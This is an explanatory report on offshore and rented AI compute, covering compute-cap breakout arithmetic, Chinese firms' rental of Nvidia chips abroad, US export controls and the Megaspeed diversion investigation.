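# Offshore and rented AI compute in American and Chinese capacity to break a compute cap

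## Territory, ownership and use: who controls an AI chip abroad

Offshore compute is computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) located outside the territory of the state whose firms own, operate or use it. Chinese developers rent American-designed chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and American companies run data centers in the Gulf, Europe and much of the Americas. The arrangement is common because a developer can use a chip on another continent over a network without possessing it. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* examines four foundations of AI (connectivity, compute, data and skills) and describes compute as the most traded.

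Several researchers and campaigners have proposed that states agree on a compute cap, which would limit the AI compute a state may hold or the size of the training runs it may allow. A state attempts a breakout when it abandons such a cap, openly or covertly, to train a model the cap forbids. Its breakout time runs from the decision to break the cap to the end of the forbidden training run. That time depends heavily on how many chips the state can use, and chips in other countries make this number hard to determine. No such cap exists yet, so any account of a breakout must be inferred from hardware, contracts and current law.

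### Training clusters and the time a run takes

Engineers measure the work of training a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. They measure the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, reaches a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (This is the "dense" figure, which leaves out a hardware shortcut for skipping zeros.)

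One chip is far too little to train a large AI model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak would need about 240 years to do that much computation. It would also have too little memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would fill 25 H100s, not counting the working data for training.

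Developers train a model on a cluster of thousands of chips, usually in one building or campus, linked by a network fast enough that they behave as one machine. Each chip handles a slice of the model or of the training data. After every step, the chips must exchange results and update the model before the next step can begin, so a slow link leaves expensive hardware idle. Ten thousand chips in one hall are therefore much more useful for training than the same chips spread over twenty cities, though the scattered chips may serve a finished model to users just as well.

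The size of a run follows from a short formula:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the peak that the chips achieve in practice, after waiting, faults and restarts. Rearranged for time, the formula becomes:

seconds = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization)

A cluster of 100,000 H100s at an assumed utilization of 40% delivers about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 29 days, and a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 293. Doubling the number of chips halves the time if the network is fast enough to maintain that utilization. Breakout time is longer than these run times because someone first has to clear other work off the machines, gather data and get the software running.

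Two estimates of breakout time for the same cluster can easily differ by a factor of two, depending on the number format and the share of peak speed they assume. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a run of 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100s would take around one week. The formula gives 7.3 days if the chips work at their full 16-bit peak the whole time, and 18 days at 40% of that peak. One week is realistic if the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, and reaches about half of that higher peak.

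Chips also differ, so analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance. Nvidia's later B200 has a 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion operations per second and counts as roughly 2.3 H100s. The H200 has the same peak as the H100, so it counts as one, although its larger memory makes it better for many jobs.

American export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For the H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its 8-bit peak gives the same result (1,979 × 8), so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting speed at a different precision. Regulators use TPP to decide which individual chips need an export license, whereas H100-equivalents measure a whole stock of chips. Neither measure accounts for whether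 the chips share a network, so a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents might still lack a cluster that could train a frontier model.

### Five parties with a hold on the same chip

The World Bank divides access to compute into buying and renting. The largest AI companies buy chips, which is expensive but gives them exclusive use. Most others rent from a cloud provider and accept less control. A rented chip can involve many parties.

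A hypothetical data center outside Bangkok has 10,000 H100s. A leasing company in Singapore owns the chips. A Japanese cloud company runs the machines and decides who may log in. A Chinese developer rents the entire cluster for two years and trains its models on it from an office in Hangzhou. Nvidia designed the chips in California, so American export law still applies to them in Thailand.

| Party | What it can do by itself | What it lacks |
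|---|---|---|
| Thailand (host state) | Enter the building, cut the power, seize the machines, stop them at the border | Passwords, and staff who know the cluster |
| Singaporean company (owner) | Sell the chips, or take them back when the contracts allow | Day-to-day access, and sight of what the chips are doing |
| Japanese company (operator) | Open and close accounts, watch power use and network traffic, stop a job | Title to the chips |
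| Chinese developer (customer) | Choose what to train, copy the finished model home | Any means of keeping the machines on if the others object |
| United States (state whose export law follows the chip) | Forbid sales, transfers or uses, withhold replacements, punish firms that disobey | Any presence in the building |

A home state is the state where a company that owns, operates or uses the chips, or that company's ultimate parent, has its headquarters. The Bangkok cluster has three home states (Singapore, Japan and China), so the term is ambiguous unless it is tied to a particular company.

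Researchers have defined control over AI compute in different ways. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, treats compute governance as a power of the states that host the chips. In the later *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), the same three researchers ask how much compute is on a country's territory, and what nationality the data centers' owners and the chip vendors have. On that scheme, the Bangkok cluster is Thai by location, Singaporean by ownership and American by chip vendor. The scheme leaves out the Japanese operator and the Chinese customer, although they are the ones who run and use the machines.

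Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examine who operates data centers outside the United States. International law recognizes a state's authority over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. A government can therefore use a company headquartered in its country as a "jurisdictional hook" into a foreign data center. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024, and weighted them by investment value because chip counts were mostly secret. American companies operated 48% of the projects by value, and identified host-country companies operated 11%. No operator was known for 36%. Every AI project with information on its processors used American-designed ones.

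From these figures, Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government may have a legal claim on about 76% of the world's compute. They add the 54% located in the United States to 48% of the remainder. They acknowledge that the estimate is rough. It uses money as a proxy for chips and includes projects that were only planned. It also probably omits many Chinese data centers, which would make the 76% too high.

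Their warning that a claim is not the same as control matters more for a breakout. Several governments can have a claim on one building, and which of them gets its way depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) reduces the matter to operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, decide, and act on the decision. By that test, the Japanese operator has the most control over the Bangkok cluster hour to hour. Thailand can overrule it within days by sending the police. American pressure works more slowly. Machines already installed can keep computing after an export ban, but they age, break and need replacing, and Washington can hurt the companies' other business.

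States can also bargain away some of these powers. Estonia keeps backup copies of its digital services on its own hardware in Luxembourg, and the World Bank reports that the two governments gave the site the same rights as a conventional embassy. Luxembourg has promised to stay out, but it is uncertain whether any host would extend that promise to a training cluster during an arms-control crisis.

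The invented case shows most clearly that stopping a training run is far easier than continuing one. Thailand and the operator can each end the Chinese developer's run, as can the owner or the United States, though with more delay. To continue, the developer needs all of them to comply, or at least not to notice.

### Why chips abroad trouble a compute cap

Chips abroad create different problems for a cap on training runs than for a cap on holdings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them give numbers, with strict ceilings for a single run between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier would reach the lower ceiling in seven hours and the higher one in nearly ten months. A run ceiling can apply wherever the chips are, but someone has to detect the run. For rented chips, the operator is best placed to do that,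 and it may be a company from a country that never signed the agreement.

Speed limits come closer to a limit on holdings. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. A limit on a state's total holdings would also need a rule that assigns each chip to a state. If every party declares only the chips on its own soil and Thailand is not a party, nobody counts the Bangkok cluster. If one country declares the chips on its territory and another declares the chips its firms rent, the same chips are counted twice. The data would be poor in any case. The World Bank says information on countries' AI chips is scarce because companies guard it as a trade secret, governments treat it as a security matter, and no common reporting standard exists.

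Suppose a cap allows each side 60,000 H100-equivalents, and one side has 60,000 at home while its firms rent another 40,000 abroad. It complies if chips are counted by territory, even though it has 100,000 in use. A forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization would take 49 days on the home chips, or 29 days on all 100,000 if the network could join the sites. Counting by use closes that loophole, but the state then has to give up 40,000 chips. If it gives up chips at home, it keeps only 20,000 that no foreigner can switch off, and the same run would take 146 days on those. It would probably drop the rented chips first, or argue that they should count for less.

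China could lose access to rented chips even without a crisis. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. An American rule on remote access in November 2026 has since put that supply in doubt, though how much China loses depends on enforcement.

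*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower, illustrates how much the difference matters. In its main example, a follower that starts six months behind and breaks the pause catches up with the leader in 12.0 months. If it has as much compute as the leader, it needs 4.4 months. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to that time, so the better-equipped follower requires about 2.7 times as much. These times depend on the model's assumptions, and they measure catching up with a rival rather than finishing one forbidden run. Even so, offshore chips that a follower can really use should shorten the time it needs, while chips that a host or an operator would cut off should shorten it much less.

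### The state of US–China talks in December 2026

No compute cap binds the United States or China as of December 2026. The closest thing to a forum for one is a dialogue that the two governments announced in late September, after a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement, which set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits; "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and was otherwise almost identical. Both provided for a channel to report AI incidents and another exchange in or by November.

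On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected shared practices for testing models before release, human judgment in command of the technology, and direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Specialists who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for reporting incidents but no talks on comprehensive AI governance.

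Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement was in none of the written statements released after the talks. Even as Bessent described it, the agreement concerns weapons and command and does not limit chips or training runs. Trump has meanwhile declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

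The Commerce Department unilaterally issued its remote-access rule on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The rule limits what compute Chinese firms may rent but does not restrict American holdings. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss import duties and the future of the tariff truce (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

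## ByteDance and other Chinese firms renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies began renting Nvidia chips abroad more than two years before the American remote-access rule of November 2026. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers.

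For most of that time, renting appeared lawful. American export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and from late 2023 they also restricted sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. But as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains, they did not expressly stop a Malaysian or Japanese company from buying the chips and selling computing time to a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, now maintains that its 2023 rule covered such services all along.

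### Export limits in Washington, import limits in Beijing

In April 2025, the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, cites two people with direct knowledge who said offshore training then increased steadily. They said ByteDance, which develops the Doubao models, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. Neither company commented, and the sources gave no chip numbers, so their account is better evidence that offshore training happens than of its scale.

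Beijing's own restrictions also drive some of the demand for chips abroad. The Information reported in November 2025 that Chinese regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers. ByteDance had bought more of them that year than any other Chinese firm, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*. In January 2026, President Trump approved limited exports of the H200, but Chinese customs told Nvidia that the chips could not enter. Beijing softened its position later that month, but American officials were still reporting no sales, according to The Online Citizen's March article *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia*. By November, Beijing was blocking H200s at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Beijing could bring part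 of this offshore compute back to China by letting in the H200 for as long as Washington allows the sales.

### A rented run, from hard drives to finished model

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in their suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The Wall Street Journal reported the trip without naming the company, and Mint republished the account.

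Engineers did most of the preparation in China, spending more than eight weeks optimizing the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left the country. They carried the data on hard drives because an internet transfer could have taken months. Sending 80 terabytes takes about 74 days at 100 megabits per second but about a week at one gigabit per second, so a large cloud company with fast international lines may not need to carry drives.

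Nvidia's training servers of that generation usually hold eight chips, which would make about 2,400 chips in all. If they were H100s running at 40% utilization, they could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in roughly 37 days. A run of that size is small by 2026 standards, but it would exceed the strictest proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

The engineers returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Five hundred gigabytes would cross the same 100-megabit line in about 11 hours. A host state that wants to stop a run like this has weeks to act while the chips are working, but very little time afterwards. Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model, at intervals during a run. If they send these home and the cluster is then shut down, they lose only the work done since the last copy, though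 they need another cluster to finish.

The company had first used this data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began auditing the users of their chips more strictly, and late that year the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers also split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs, after using only one a year earlier. They had some reason to worry about scrutiny. In May 2025, soon after the trip, the Commerce Department warned American companies to take steps to prevent customers from training Chinese AI models on American chips.

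An inspector would have to trace the customer's ownership through the offshore holding company to assign this cluster to China, because the customer's name and place of registration point to Malaysia.

The Irish Times reports that large Chinese firms typically lease a data center that a non-Chinese company owns and operates. China bars them from taking private data out of the country, so when a Chinese client wants a model customized with its own data, that training must happen in China. Customization normally takes a small fraction of the compute used in the original training run. The data restriction would probably be a weak obstacle to a breakout, since the companies already export enough data to train their main models and Beijing could waive the rule. Chinese companies are also shifting inference, the work of answering users' requests, to domestic chips.

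### ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani

The Wall Street Journal reported a much larger arrangement on March 12, 2026. ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a company founded in Singapore, to deploy about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Each system is a rack of 72 B200 chips joined by a fast internal network, so the total is about 36,000 chips. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, according to the Reuters summary by Tanna and Christy. That is about $5 million a rack.

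Those 36,000 chips would equal about 82,000 H100s. At 40% utilization they could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 36 days if one fast network connects all the racks, but it is unclear whether one does. ByteDance planned to use them for research and development outside China and to serve customers abroad. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* notes that the company already had AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Staff outside China could therefore direct some of the work.

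Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, was to supply the racks, which Aolani would own and operate for ByteDance to use. Aolani had already been leasing a smaller cluster of H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, in Tom's Hardware, suggests that the earlier cluster tested whether ByteDance could use such a service and whether American regulators would object.

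Nvidia had no objection because the chips would go to Malaysia and stay there. Exports of such chips to Malaysia did not typically require an American license at the time. Aolani was not a Chinese company, and ByteDance was not on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that may not receive controlled American goods without a license. An Nvidia spokesperson argued that the rules allowed clouds outside controlled countries "by design", and that turning the business away would hand it to foreign competitors. Aolani said it complied with all export rules and that its customers neither owned the chips nor had claims over them.

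Aolani's ownership may be less substantial than that statement suggests. When the Journal reported the plan, the company had about $100 million worth of hardware, and the new racks would cost 25 times that. Someone had reportedly made initial payments, but it was not clear who was financing the rest. Cloud companies can use outside money to buy more hardware than they could otherwise afford. In a smaller deal in 2025, a fund manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then used investors' money to buy hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data center, according to Mint. If lenders pay for Aolani's racks because ByteDance has promised to rent them, ByteDance has a good deal of influence over Aolani even though it owns none of the chips.

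Aivres did similar business in Indonesia. It sold 32 racks with about 2,300 chips to the telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million, after Indosat had secured INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, as the customer. The racks are probably in Indonesia, and INF Tech uses them remotely. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...* places the installed servers in China, but it also reports that export lawyers considered the arrangement compliant, and American rules forbade shipping those chips to China. The same article reports that Inspur, which Washington blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on Chinese military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres' parent company.

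It is uncertain how much of the Malaysian cluster exists, and the 36,000 chips in the Journal's report are best read as a plan. In September 2026, Aolani announced another 22,000 chips for Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, with credit support under an agreement with Nvidia. The press release, *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), gives a total of "over 48,000" after the expansion and does not mention ByteDance. Subtracting the new chips leaves about 26,000, which is fewer than 36,000 even before counting Aolani's older H100s. ByteDance's cluster may have shrunk, or the new order may include part of it, with newer chips replacing the B200s.

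The cluster would have been large but not ByteDance's main source of chips. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the company intended to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it could buy them for use in China. The Malaysian cluster would cost less than a fifth of that. Under the November rule, Aolani may also need an American license to keep serving ByteDance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule allows 90 days to obtain a license for certain existing arrangements. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

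### Rented clusters in Japan, Australia and Europe

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, is the only user of a data center near Osaka, Japan, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Russian by ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. The data center's B200 chips belong to Datasection, a Japanese firm that used to sell marketing services. In July 2025, Datasection signed a $406 million contract with a customer it did not name and agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200s, which arrived in August. An $800 million deal followed for a site in Sydney, where the first 10,000 chips, of the newer B300 type, were to cost $521 million. In both deals, the customer promised to pay about 50% more than the price of the first chips.

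Sources told the Financial Times that the unnamed customer was Tencent and that a Tokyo company called NowNaw acted as intermediary. Tencent had reserved most of the first 15,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 34,000 H100s, for three years. But Datasection can cancel if American rules change, so Tencent's access is less secure than the contract's length implies. Datasection expected to find other customers easily and thought its machines would be idle for about a week at worst, so it has no commercial reason to defy Washington for a Chinese client.

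ByteDance's use of Nvidia chips in Norway came to light through the British company Nscale's plan to sell shares in the United States. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway*, reports that Nscale's filings did not mention ByteDance directly, but a supporting document listed its Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, as a significant customer. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The cluster is modest, at about 4,600 H100-equivalents, but an inventory based on customers' names would have attributed it to Singapore.

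Nvidia has since told data center companies not to give Chinese customers more than 49% of their capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Tencent's exclusive use of the Osaka site would break that limit. The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal both reported in 2025 that Chinese firms were also expanding their access to data centers in the Middle East, but neither identified a particular cluster there.

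### DeepSeek's training in China

DeepSeek did not follow Alibaba and ByteDance abroad, according to Financial Times sources cited in The Irish Times. It had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans took effect. It was also working closely with Huawei, which had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's Hangzhou headquarters to help adapt Chinese chips for AI training.

According to The Decoder, The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was training on thousands of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) that smugglers had physically moved into China from Southeast Asian data centers. If the report is right, DeepSeek did train in China, but partly on hardware that had previously been offshore compute. Both this report and the earlier account are about a year old, so they are weak evidence of where DeepSeek trains its models now.

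### The allegation against Moonshot AI

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of using Nvidia chips in Thailand. He wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, part of the newer Blackwell Ultra line, and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". He also said Moonshot had copied the abilities of Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3* gives the full wording.

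This sentence contains two claims that some news reports merged. Chiacu, writing for Reuters, wrote that Moonshot acquired the servers and used them in Thailand. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, which carried the AFP report, described the purchase and the access separately, as Kratsios had. The difference matters legally. If Moonshot bought the servers, the seller needed an American license wherever they went, because Moonshot is headquartered in Beijing. If it only rented time in Thailand, the arrangement looked lawful under the rules as BIS was enforcing them in July 2026.

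Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) notes that Kratsios published no evidence. He also did not specify in his post how many chips were involved or who operated them. Moonshot had not responded publicly by the following day, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry later rejected the charge of copying American models, in a statement that CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* summarizes. The claim about Thailand remains an official allegation that has been neither proved nor specifically denied.

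CNBC's sources described talks by Moonshot about clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, mainly for inference, though one source also mentioned an interest in training. One of the sources said the talks took place after the White House's accusation, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*. Moonshot did not comment on this report either. The talks make it more plausible that the company rents chips abroad, but they do not confirm that it did so in Thailand.

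### Chinese-owned data centers and the guidance of May 2026

A Chinese company can also build a data center abroad and fill it with chips it owns. It then needs no foreign owner or operator, and its own staff decide who may log in. The main outsiders with power over the machines are the host state and the US government.

Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data center operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Some of them offer colocation, providing the building, power and cooling while customers install their own machines. A Chinese-run building may therefore contain no Chinese-owned chips, so counting buildings would be a poor way to estimate China's compute abroad.

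American law has restricted owning chips more strictly than renting them. Starting in November 2023, exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. In January 2025, the Biden administration folded this requirement into its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new system, which left it unclear whether the older requirement for Chinese subsidiaries had also lapsed.

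BIS answered that question a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, which states that the requirement had applied all along. The agency acted after an anonymous paper about the loophole circulated in Washington, according to *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times.

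Nobody has established how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during that year. One industry source told Reuters the number was in the hundreds of thousands, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought they had "very likely" bought at scale. An Nvidia official said the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already barred it by letter from making such sales without a license. These statements can all be true if the chips came through server makers and resellers, or from a competitor such as AMD. But even 200,000 chips would be more than five times the number in the planned Aolani cluster, and a single anonymous estimate is weak evidence for so many.

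Under the guidance, BIS allowed "bona fide" data center operators to keep using and servicing their installed chips until further notice, provided they otherwise followed the export rules.

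## Megaspeed and the movement of offshore chips into China

A chip in a Malaysian data center can be shipped to China, giving Chinese firms compute that no foreign host or operator could switch off. American law forbids such shipments without a license. Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, is involved in the largest suspected case apart from one that American prosecutors have already taken to court. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it also sent chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged it as of late November 2026.

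### Megaspeed's purchases and affiliates

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company partly owned by the central government. 7Road split it off in 2023. In early 2024, Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia hardware between June 2024 and June 2025, worth nearly $2 billion in all. Most of it came from Aivres, the server maker that was later to supply ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. The newspaper could not establish where Megaspeed got the money.

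Bloomberg later reached a higher total by using Indonesian as well as Malaysian customs records up to November 2025. It counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 chips. More than half of the chips were Blackwells, according to a summary by Crypto News Navigator.

The machines were meant for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that customers would use remotely. Alibaba was one of the main customers. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, also put millions of dollars into Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*.

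Under the license requirement for Chinese subsidiaries, these purchases were lawful only if Megaspeed was not a Chinese company. Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. On paper, it belongs to a shell company owned by its Singaporean director. But a human resources manager in the Singapore office told The New York Times that most of the directors were based in China and rarely visited, and that most of the clients were Chinese. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, found that some of the ultimate owners may have ties to China. This evidence suggests that a check of registered shareholders was too narrow, but it doesn't prove that Megaspeed was legally Chinese.

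### Unopened boxes and a gap of 50,000 chips

In September 2024, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's site at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes. This worried American officials because uninstalled machines are easy to ship elsewhere after an inspection. Three people familiar with the visit told The New York Times that officials suspected some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

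Two later counts differ by about 50,000 chips, which gives a better idea of how many might be missing. The customs records showed 136,000 chips, while Nvidia's staff catalogued Megaspeed servers equivalent to about 86,000, according to passages from Bloomberg's investigation quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The difference was greatest for the newest chips, the Blackwells. Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of them, while the customs records implied more than 68,000.

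Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates the missing chips at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. In one well-networked cluster, these chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 26 days at 40% utilization. No public evidence shows that even a large share of them is at one site.

The gap has other possible explanations. Chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia's staff did not visit, and customs records contain errors. Epoch AI therefore says that anywhere from zero to 50,000 of these chips may have reached China.

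In October 2025, an Nvidia spokesman said that employees had visited Megaspeed that week, found no evidence of diversion and confirmed that it was running a small commercial cloud as American rules allowed. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's decision in June 2025 to put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. The Commerce and Justice departments revealed the listing in a joint statement in November 2026, which Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* quotes, but they did not say why Nvidia had stopped selling. The decision did not necessarily cut off Megaspeed's supply, because Bloomberg's customs data show another batch of Blackwells arriving in late 2025. If those records are right, the chips probably came through a server maker or reseller.

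Some restricted hardware reached a Chinese data center with links to Megaspeed. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times on November 27, 2026, describes filings in which the company Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips as collateral for a bank loan. Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, has ties to investors in the site. Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed and calls the relationship ordinary commercial cooperation. In 2024, Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of the same project and presented it as its largest data center, without naming the country.

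Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the hardware, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. Its reporters traced the rack's serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which declined to say who had bought it. The serial number identified the machine, but only private sales records could show where it had left the legal supply chain. A single rack would also account for very little of the gap.

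Singapore's authorities have said less about Megaspeed than American authorities have. The police told The New York Times in 2025 that they were investigating the company for breaching local laws, but did not say which ones. That June, Singaporean officers had joined BIS agents for an on-site check at Megaspeed, where they interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the American joint statement does not identify the rules Megaspeed may have broken or the items involved.

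### The Entity List action of November 2026

On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, effective immediately. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* lists the six as Swiftdata, Apex, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). Swiftdata owns Megaspeed.

BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies could divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. The standard printed in the Federal Register requires reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS therefore does not have to prove that the companies have diverted chips. A committee from several departments can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote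 to remove one.

Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to seek legal remedies. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with American export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

The listing requires a license for exports, re-exports and transfers within a country when a listed company is a party, and BIS will normally refuse the license. It does not turn off or confiscate machines that Megaspeed has already installed, but Megaspeed will struggle to replace its chips as they age. Spare parts and maintenance components also become harder to obtain, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Transferring the controlled machines to another Malaysian company would also require a license, so the listing discourages a lawful sale.

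Two other measures could affect the installed machines sooner. Malaysia has said it will tell its data centers not to host or serve the seven firms, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Under the separate American rule on remote access, chips already in a data center can need a new authorization if their use changes, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

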